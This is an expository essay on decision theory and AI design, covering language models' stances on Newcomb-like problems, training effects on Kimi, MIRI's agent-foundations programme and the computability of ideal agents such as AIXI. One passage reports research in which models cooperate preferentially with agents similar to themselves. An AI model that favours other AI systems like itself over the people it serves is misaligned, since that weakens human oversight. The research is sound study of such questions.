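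The trend towards EDT could also come from what developers train on. The correlation between understanding and rejecting CDT is 0.97 across Anthropic's models, but only about 0.5 across OpenAI's. Also, not every attitude question measures what it seems to. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT might also think no warning is necessary.

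Small changes to the question can also change a model's answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem, and all took one box. When the author cut the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two. The author takes a switch as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. But EDT also recommends two boxes at the lower prize, because with the 99% accurate predictor that DeepSeek assumed, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking two about $1,010. Grok did the same calculation and still took one box, which is harder to reconcile with EDT.

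### What training does to choices

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Anthropic mentions an argument that this should push models towards CDT, because it favours actions that cause high reward. For simpler learners that estimate the average reward of each action, mathematicians can show that if the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable". This means that every action the learner takes under the policy has the highest expected reward for an agent already following it.

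Suppose a predictor knows how often such a learner takes one box, but not what it will do in a particular round. If the learner takes one box 90% of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $901,000, so the learner starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. The only policy the learner can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns $1,000. In some other games with predictors, the learner's policy can never settle, although the frequencies of its actions may. These results cover only the learner's choices, since it has no way to express a view about decision theory.

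*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on both an AI's choices and its answers. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on games against a copy of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers took 16 responses and graded each by its average score against the other 15.

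Suppose 8 responses cooperate and 8 defect. A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though 16 cooperators would average 1 and 16 defectors would average 0. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way.

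This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the researchers changed what earned points in the games and the answers to abstract questions changed accordingly. But they designed the games to make the effect easy to find, and they doubt that developers would train a commercial model on anything so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity to another agent can lead a model to cooperate with it. The paper measures similarity partly by how often two agents give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. EDT or FDT would often recommend cooperating with similar agents, but a model that simply favoured agents like itself would also cooperate, so the choice alone does not show why the model made it.

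Kimi's answers after training also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi never answered "yes" in 20 attempts before training, but did so 18 times afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered "yes", before or after training.

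## The objection that decisions are too hard to formalise

Training changed Kimi's answers, but nobody wrote down a principle for it to follow. A designer who wants to state the principle in advance has to specify five things. For the delivery robot, they would be:

- The available actions. The list might contain "take the bridge" and "take the tunnel", or every command the robot can send to its motors. If it leaves out radioing ahead to ask whether the bridge is open, the robot will never consider asking.
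- The observations. The designer has to say what counts as one. A camera image does, but it is less clear whether the temperature of the robot's own processor does.
- A world model. This is a set of hypotheses about how the world works, with a starting probability for each. It has to cover the robot itself and anyone who might predict or damage it.
- Preferences. Scores of 10, 7 and 0 for early, on-time and late delivery leave out whether the robot may knock someone over to arrive early.
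- A rule for counterfactuals. This gives what would happen if the robot took each action, including those it will not take.

Soares and Fallenstein concentrate on the last of the five items. They take consistent preferences for granted and set aside how to identify the available actions and what counts as an observation. AIXI's definition settles all five, but only because it places AIXI outside its world. A fixed channel carries AIXI's actions out and its observations in, and also delivers a number that represents its preferences. A robot that is part of its world has no such channel.

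So people can write down complete procedures. The objection is that they can't write down a good one for an agent inside its world, or that it would be no use if they did. It comes in three versions, each of which would be enough to defeat the original plan:

1. There is no correct formalisation to find.
2. There is one, but nobody will find it before people build very capable AI.
3. Someone could find it in time, but it would not help anyone build a safe AI.

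### Whether a correct formalisation exists

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but they cannot calculate it from a few traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning is more like momentum. If that view is right, it is natural to expect an ideal decision theory. Ngo was sceptical of it, partly because the intelligence we can observe, in brains and neural networks, is very messy.

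The comparison was prompted by a conversation about morality, in which Ngo said that evolution gave people a jumble of intuitions, so it was fine if some of them contradicted each other. A friend replied that people can't simply accept a contradiction, just as someone who feels that 51 is prime can't make that an axiom, since 51 is 3 × 17. The friend expected such contradictions to break the thinking of a much more intelligent mind. Ngo thought that even a much smarter agent might be as inconsistent as people are. He has since written that his position changed dramatically and that he now accepts something very close to the view he had criticised.

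*Agent foundations* offers computation as an encouraging precedent. Turing worked out what machines can compute through mathematics rather than experiments, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. A commenter objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. On this view, computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the successes of theory, such as information theory, have been valuable enough to justify the failures.

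These precedents do not settle the question. Ngo's comparison is also about a theory that describes intelligent systems in general, while a designer needs only one good procedure. For example, the rules of long multiplication give the right answer to 17 × 23 without describing how people estimate it in their heads.

The results so far suggest that the difficulty lies in choosing among the many exact procedures researchers have found, because the mathematics does not determine which one to use. AIXI's choices depend on its reference machine, and the behaviour of agents with a reflective oracle depends on which oracle they use. The proposed treatments of counterfactuals require someone to decide which agents are related or which facts to ignore. If this pattern continues, there may be no uniquely correct formalisation, but designers could still choose one and give their reasons. The danger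 is that an agent built on a poor choice might see no reason to change it.

### Whether anyone will find it in time

MIRI called its attempt to find such a theory "highly reliable agent design". In 2016, Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends grants, assessed five of MIRI's recent results with help from four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 and decided against one of $1.5 million a year for two years.

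This is limited evidence about decision theory. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves, so none directly addressed how an agent should choose. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured work by newer staff. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress.

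One of the five was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. A prominent machine learning researcher later reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, largely because of this review (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). It was still sceptical of MIRI's research overall but now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

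MIRI became less hopeful. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recounts that it focused on agent foundations from 2013, then moved most of its effort in 2017 to research with more engineering. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that this newer programme had "largely failed". In the update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. In a poll of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

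Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce frameworks for regulation.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

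We can learn more from MIRI's decisions about the deadline than about the theory. The programme that Soares said had failed was the later one, and the reason given in 2024 was lack of time, not that the questions had no answers. More money might not have changed this. Readers commenting on *What just happened*, an August 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, were still arguing about whether a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a self-improving AI.

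The work continues elsewhere. In 2025, Demski and colleagues published their tiling results, Wyeth and Hutter analysed joint AIXI, and a team mostly at Google developed its theory of embedded agents. Some of these researchers still aim for safety by design. A 2025 review of the field, quoted in the forum thread *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, describes a plan to understand agents rigorously and eventually design architectures that "remain stable and safe under self-reflection".

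### Whether it would help

The most detailed criticism of MIRI's plan is Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), which he wrote as head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme. Dewey accepted much of the reasoning behind the plan. He understood MIRI to be arguing that designers should first develop a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, because without one they will make many mistakes, even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to intervene once the AI is capable enough.

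Dewey agreed that AIXI and CDT were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the first advanced AIs. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair a real one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker kind of help. For example, a researcher might be able to describe an input-predicting neural network as a rough version of AIXI's prediction method without learning anything about how the network might fail.

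He was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. As a possible excuse, he considered that few philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory either, though he thought it was good philosophy. He put the philosophers' lack of interest down to social dynamics and poor communication, but he did not think this could fully explain the AI researchers' reaction, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers had generally understood the papers they criticised.

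Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help if researchers did relatively little other alignment work, and about 10% if they did a reasonable amount. He thought the most promising alternative was to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He still supported some of MIRI's research, because few others would fund it and a 10% chance was worth pursuing.

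Soares replied that he did not expect an AI's code to need to be bug-free or proved safe before it was worth running. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. He was more concerned about early choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. He compared these to a choice made in the early 1970s for the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. Programs that miss the zero can read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and this still causes security flaws. Soares also thought that basic theory would help with many kinds of failure at once, so he did not expect each theoretical problem to match a particular failure.

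The sceptics were right about the kind of AI people would build. Open Philanthropy's advisers had strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Today's leading systems are neural networks whose workings are learned in training rather than designed, so a decision theory cannot serve as their blueprint.

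It is harder to judge whether learning from people is enough. The approach drew heavily on Paul Christiano's ideas, and a commenter on Dewey's essay worried that it looked more promising only because fewer people had scrutinised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that MIRI would face many of the same problems. For example, logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning.

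A decision theory may also be useful even if it is not complete enough to build an AI from. Someone who understands why CDT recommends paying the blackmailer knows what to test a trained model for. Designers can also specify part of a system and train the rest. In the Go program AlphaGo, engineers wrote the search through possible moves but trained the networks that judge positions. A theory of the search does not explain why the networks rate one position above another. Both approaches help, but neither lets people know how an AI decides just by reading its design.

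### Leaving the theory to the AI

If people cannot find the right decision theory, they might build an AI to find it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a system that works out which theory humans would want if they had more time to think. They say it should not use its own judgement of what is best, because an agent that starts with CDT would choose a successor with some of the same flaws.

But the system would have to make decisions while it did the research. If it followed CDT, for example, someone who had its original code could blackmail it. So its makers would have to trust its initial theory at least enough to get it through the research. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that anyone understood decision theory well enough even for that.

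They add that makers who adopted CDT as a stopgap would still have to formalise it. That would mean identifying the action among the machine's transistors, listing the available policies and defining an observation. The focus of the research might change, but it would still be research on decision theory.

This is convincing for an AI designed from a specification. But a trained system makes choices before anyone has answered these questions, much as people do. Dewey thought such a system could learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they are unsure which decision theory is right. He also wanted it to check with people more often in unfamiliar situations. He quoted Christiano's argument that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If its starting point is roughly right, it will ask them what to do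 and avoid manipulating them, and so gradually improve.

Delegation may therefore need less theory than Soares and Fallenstein supposed, but it would make the system less transparent. The makers would know that the system reasons in ways people approve of, but they couldn't explain why it chooses well. They would also need to recognise a good theory when the system offered one. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, so a system that asked what humans would endorse might get conflicting answers.

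### What AI-written proofs change

Part of any answer would be mathematics, which a computer can check, but until recently writing proofs in a checkable form was extremely slow. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

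Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explained that language models suit this work because, even if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Most of the proofs show only that a program will not crash with a memory error on any input up to 64 megabytes, whereas the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires.

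Engineers had already written "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically turned these tests into formal claims, so Claude did not have to decide what was worth proving. In another part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression program follows a published standard. The claims were easy to state because people already agreed on what the software should do.

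In mathematics, too, a claim can be far easier to state than to prove. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Scientific American (2015) describes the theorem as quite simple, but puts its proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presents the statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, using an axiom that let van Doorn leave out the proofs.

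Decision theory has no such agreed statement. Suppose the delivery robot's makers ask an AI to prove that the robot always takes the best action. They must first define "best", which includes saying what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. If the definition is bad, the proof could be valid but useless. Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based procedure can name Med as the best policy for a program that always outputs Low, although High has a larger payoff. That answer would be wrong even if a computer confirmed that it follows from the procedure's definition.

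People who verify software for a living see the same shift. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the program and the assumptions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

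AI does help with stating claims, at least for software. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code, asked a Claude model to formalise part of Anthropic's own software. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. People and models have to spell out their assumptions to write a formal version, and they often notice mistakes that way. However, this software already had a purpose that the formal version could capture.

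There is less evidence for decision theory itself. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell reported that Lorell tries to give language models part of their work at least once a day on average. The models were best at finding known facts, and occasionally combined a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were "almost always useless". When asked later about newer models, including Claude Fable, the colleague said they were better at what earlier models could already do, but that it was too soon to tell whether they could help with new theory.

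*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored, is a more encouraging example. It treats a person at different times as several players in a game, and examines how these players can end up with a bad result even when the person's preferences do not change. The problem resembles that of the forgetful agent that pressed the red button twice. The post introduces new definitions of equilibrium based on what a player could gain by changing a single move. AI helped substantially in developing the mathematics.

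AI that makes proofs easier to produce could also speed up the search for the right definitions. A researcher who proposes a new account of counterfactuals could have an AI work out its consequences in a day, and drop the account if they were absurd. Wyeth might have learned sooner that his theorem about embedded agents did not hold. But people would still have to agree on which consequences are absurd. If an AI proved that, under some theory, an agent should take the box with the bomb in it, MacAskill would reject the theory for that reason and Demski would not.

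## The objection that the computation is too large

Even if people agreed on which action is best in every case, someone would still have to build a machine that finds it in time. The fourth premise of the case for transparent design was that a version of the ideal that real computers can run keeps the properties that made the ideal worth having. The computation could be too large because no program can do it, it takes too long, or it needs more memory than the machine has.

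### How far each ideal is from a real computer

Proof-based UDT has to check that no proof of a certain kind exists, so it needs a halting oracle. An ordinary program can still approach UDT's answer by searching for proofs for a day, answering with those it has found, then searching for another day, and so on. The lists of policies and outcomes are finite, and each new proof can only move the answer to an earlier place in the search order, so the answer eventually settles. Nobody can tell when it has settled, because a later proof might still change it. Proof-based UDT is therefore limit computable. In general, an ordinary program can approach in this way whatever a program with a halting oracle can compute.

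AIXI is harder to approximate. Hutter wrote in 2003 that a program's guesses would eventually converge to AIXI's next action, though far too slowly to be useful. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that this can fail for two reasons. The first is that actions can be tied. If the bridge and the tunnel are worth exactly the same, a program's estimates may keep switching between them forever. Either action would do, but the program cannot establish that they are tied. The second reason applies only to agents with an unlimited lifetime, because the original definition of their expected reward assumes that they survive forever.

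Leike and Hutter changed that definition to let the agent take any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable. They think every ideal agent should be limit computable, because an ideal that no program can approach would be useless for guiding practical research.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable too. Kim and Lee suggest using one to ensure that AIQI's hypotheses include the truth, so in that form AIQI is no closer to running on a real computer. Logical inductors are computable, but the known algorithm finds its prices by brute force.

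| Ideal | What it takes to find its choices |
|---|---|
| AIXI as first defined, with an unlimited lifetime | More than a halting oracle, on at least one reference machine |
| Nearly optimal AIXI | Limit computable |
| Proof-based UDT | Limit computable |
| Agents with a reflective oracle | Limit computable, for some oracles |
| Logical inductor | Computable, but extraordinarily slow |
| AIXI*tl* | About *t* × 2^*l* steps per action, after a longer set-up |
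| Gödel machine | Can act at once, but may wait indefinitely for its first improvement |

### Forty thousand years for one action

AIXI*tl* considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take up to *t* steps per action. These programs are candidate agents, not hypotheses about the world. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXI*tl* works in two stages:

1. Before acting, it goes through every possible text of a chosen length and picks out the valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own reward. It keeps those programs, unless they are longer than *l* bits.
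2. For each action, it runs all the remaining programs and does what the one with the highest estimate recommends.

Without the proofs, a bad program could win with an inflated estimate. But requiring them can exclude a good program if justifying its choices takes much longer than making them.

There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so the second stage takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per action. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about the length of 12 characters of text, each program takes one step, and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Running all 2¹⁰⁰ programs (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) would then take 1.27 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, for one action.

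The set-up is even slower, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter puts its running time on the order of *P*² × 2^*P* for proofs of *P* bits. With proofs of only 200 bits, the set-up would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years.

Faster chips help very little, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. A computer a million times faster would cut the time from 40,000 years to about two weeks, but adding 20 bits to the programs would raise it back to about 40,000 years. If computers doubled in speed every two years, getting from 100-bit programs to 1,000-bit ones, which are only about 125 characters long, would take 1,800 years.

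These figures are for one method, and a better one may exist. Sorting 20 items by trying every order could take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, while an ordinary sorting program needs fewer than 100 comparisons. But sorting has a structure that programmers can exploit, and AIXI*tl* has to work whatever the world is like. Hutter expected that removing the factor of 2^*l* without losing this generality would be very difficult. Another of his algorithms removes it but adds a fixed amount of computation that is even larger.

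### A model that has to fit inside the world

More time would not solve the problem of size. Suppose a robot has a 3-bit memory, which can be in 8 states, and the rest of its world is a single on/off switch. The whole world then has 16 states, so the memory cannot have a different state for each. A larger memory does not help, because the memory is part of the world and enlarging it adds states to the world too.

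The robot can still store short laws that govern the world, just as a program can contain its own text. But to work out everything that follows from the laws, it would have to simulate a world that includes itself running the simulation. In practice it must leave things out, for example by treating a crowd as a single obstacle.

Many of the theory's guarantees assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. But for an agent inside its world, every hypothesis it can use in full detail is probably false, which undermines those guarantees. At best, the agent can have a hypothesis that is accurate about what matters for its choices.

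### Short programs and powerful ones

Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a computable method of prediction could be both simple and very general. He gave predictors unlimited time and data, and required only that they eventually stop making mistakes.

For any predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it always predicts wrongly. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its prediction. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a program of little more than 1,000 bits can generate. So a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits must itself contain roughly *n* bits or more.

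This does not necessarily rule out a short, readable design for a very capable AI, because the sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg also describes a tiny predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, at least from some point on. To predict the next digit after seeing *n* of them, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. After 50 digits, this could take 2¹⁰² steps, or about 160,000 years on the computer above. AIXI*tl*'s program is also short, little longer than the numbers that set its limits, but its running time is enormous.

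A designer could instead write a short program that learns and stores what it learns. Legg's theorem allows this, because the complexity it requires is information that a predictor cannot learn from the sequence. But people who understood the learning rule might still be unable to understand what the system had learned.

Legg also proved that every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, which he put at around 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above it, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that work on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. This is a serious obstacle to a provably universal AI, but not to proofs of narrower safety properties.

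### The ideal as a target

The usual reply is that nobody needs to carry out the ideal computation. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon wrote that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but he estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines. He proposed instead that the machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula. Chess programs used versions of this method for decades.

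The early chess programs based the structure of their search on the ideal, but they lacked its guarantee of never losing a won position. A program that looks six moves ahead can lose such a position because of a threat on the seventh. This matters little in chess, where the program can play another game, but it would matter a great deal for a guarantee that an AI's goals will never change.

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. They treated AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that could guide design, and replaced the two parts that no computer could carry out. Their agent predicts with context trees, which work out the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits, rather than by considering every program, and it samples a limited number of futures rather than considering them all. In their version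 of Pac-Man, each turn has 4 possible moves and 65,536 possible observations, so the next four turns could go about 5 × 10²¹ ways. The agent sampled 500 of these per move while learning.

The AIXI approximation built by Veness and colleagues did at least as well as two rival methods on the games used to compare them. With enough experience and search, it played close to optimally on eight small problems, including a three-card version of poker. To reach that level at tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, it needed 500,000 cycles of experience and about 4 seconds of search per cycle.

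AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, but an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may miss the benefits of exploring. Veness and colleagues therefore made their agent act at random much of the time while it was learning.

The guarantee about predictions survived in a weaker form. For any hypothesis on the agent's list, the total squared error of its predictions is at most

$$-\ln w + D$$

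where *w* is the hypothesis's starting weight and *D* measures how far its predictions are from the truth over the whole period. If a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,000 is exactly right, *D* is 0 and the total error never exceeds about 6.9. If the best hypothesis is slightly wrong, so that *D* grows by 0.01 per step, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 107. The agent thus predicts nearly as well as its best context tree, but that may be poor if the world depends on something that happened 200 bits ago.

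### Networks trained to imitate the ideal

Neural networks offer a more powerful approximation. AIXI makes predictions by a method called Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs. The best way to predict such data is to weigh up the programs that might have produced it, so in the limit this training leads to Solomonoff induction. Larger networks did better, and large ones transferred what they had learned to other tasks.

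In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through randomly generated networks and trained a model on the results. The model predicted six unfamiliar datasets better than chance, and larger versions did better. But on some artificial data, it did no better than a simple method that counts which characters tend to follow which, even though a better solution existed. Bloem's theory covers only data from programs with a limited running time, and its guarantee weakens exponentially as that limit rises.

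Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what happens to the ideal's guarantee when training is imperfect. The ideal predictor's total squared error in a world is at most about ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the world's starting weight. Suppose a trained network's average loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum. Its total error is then at most on the order of

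$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

The second term can be very large when *w* is small. Suppose an opening stretch of data has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training, and after it the network merely guesses the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the network's average loss, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct it. In a predictable world that begins with this stretch, the guessing adds 5,000 to the total squared error, while the ideal predictor's total would be about 14 if that world had a starting weight of one in a million.

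Li and Teng proved that errors of this size are possible in infinitely many worlds, but that the average extra error is at most about 0.7η when worlds occur as often as they did in training. A network can therefore do almost as well as the ideal on a broad benchmark and still fail badly in a rare situation. This is a worst case, and a real network may generalise sensibly from common situations to rare ones. But the approximation has a useful guarantee only on average, whereas Solomonoff induction has one for every computable world.

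Designers can improve the bound for an important family of situations by training on more examples from it. If 1% of the training data comes from that family, the second term becomes 100η for the family as a whole, however rare it was before. Designers must know which situations to include, so this does not help with those nobody has foreseen.

### Whether the approximation is still transparent

The answer depends on which part the designers approximate. In the agent that Veness and colleagues built, people wrote both the search and the rule for updating the context trees. People can therefore follow how the agent compares two moves and see which recent bits it used to make a prediction, although there may be too many trees to read them all.

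People know what a network trained on random programs was trained to approximate, but not how it makes a particular prediction or where it departs from the ideal. If someone trained a network to multiply, they could at least check its answers with a calculator. But no program can calculate the exact predictions of Solomonoff induction, so researchers can check the network against them only in special cases where they know the best prediction by other means.

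The ideal can still help people think about trained systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents its embedded agents as a model of today's AI agents, because both predict their own actions and what they will observe. This is a hypothesis about today's agents, which developers built in a different way.

### Theories that start from a limited machine

Some researchers define rationality for limited machines from the beginning. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did so in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking which action is best, they ask which program is best for a particular computer in particular surroundings:

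$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_M} V(p, M, E)$$

Here 𝒫 with the subscript *M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *p* on it in environment *E*. *V* already includes any loss from time spent computing. If an exact route calculation would raise the robot's expected utility by 0.5 through better deliveries but lower it by 0.8 through delay, the best program uses a quicker, rougher method. A machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best.

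This standard compares whole programs, so it needs no logical counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, it favours installing a program that takes only one box if the predictor examines the program.

Finding the best program may take as much searching as AIXI*tl* does, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. For example, suppose a robot does not know when it will have to act. It can calculate for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. If it has to act just before 15 seconds have passed, its longest completed calculation took 4 seconds. A machine four times as fast would make up for the time lost, whatever the deadline. Russell and Subramanian used such methods to construct programs for simple settings, such as a machine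 that sorts mail.

However, bounded optimality does not require the best program to be readable. The program might be a tangle of shortcuts that happens to suit its environment. People would then know by what standard it is best, but not how it makes decisions. They would also need a good description of the environment, including its rare dangers, to apply that standard.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, specifies more fully how the agent should choose. The agent faces a long series of decisions. Its hypotheses are programs that run within a time limit, and each recommends an action and estimates the reward. The agent keeps testing hypotheses with high estimates and follows those whose estimates hold up. It does not need the answer to every mathematical question or a complete model of the world.

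Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with a predictor who foresees each choice. If a hypothesis recommends both boxes and estimates $1,001,000, the agent will get only $1,000 whenever it tests that hypothesis, so it will stop trusting it. If a hypothesis recommends one box and estimates $1,000,000, its estimate will keep matching the payoff. The agent learns to take one box by comparing the results of each recommendation, without a theory of logical counterfactuals.

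This is closer to what transparent design requires, since people can read the rule by which the agent gives and withdraws trust, though they may not be able to read every program it trusts. But the guarantees concern the long run, and the agent can find out that a tempting hypothesis is wrong only by testing it. A single test, like one of AIQI's random actions, could do permanent damage, such as putting a delivery robot in the river.
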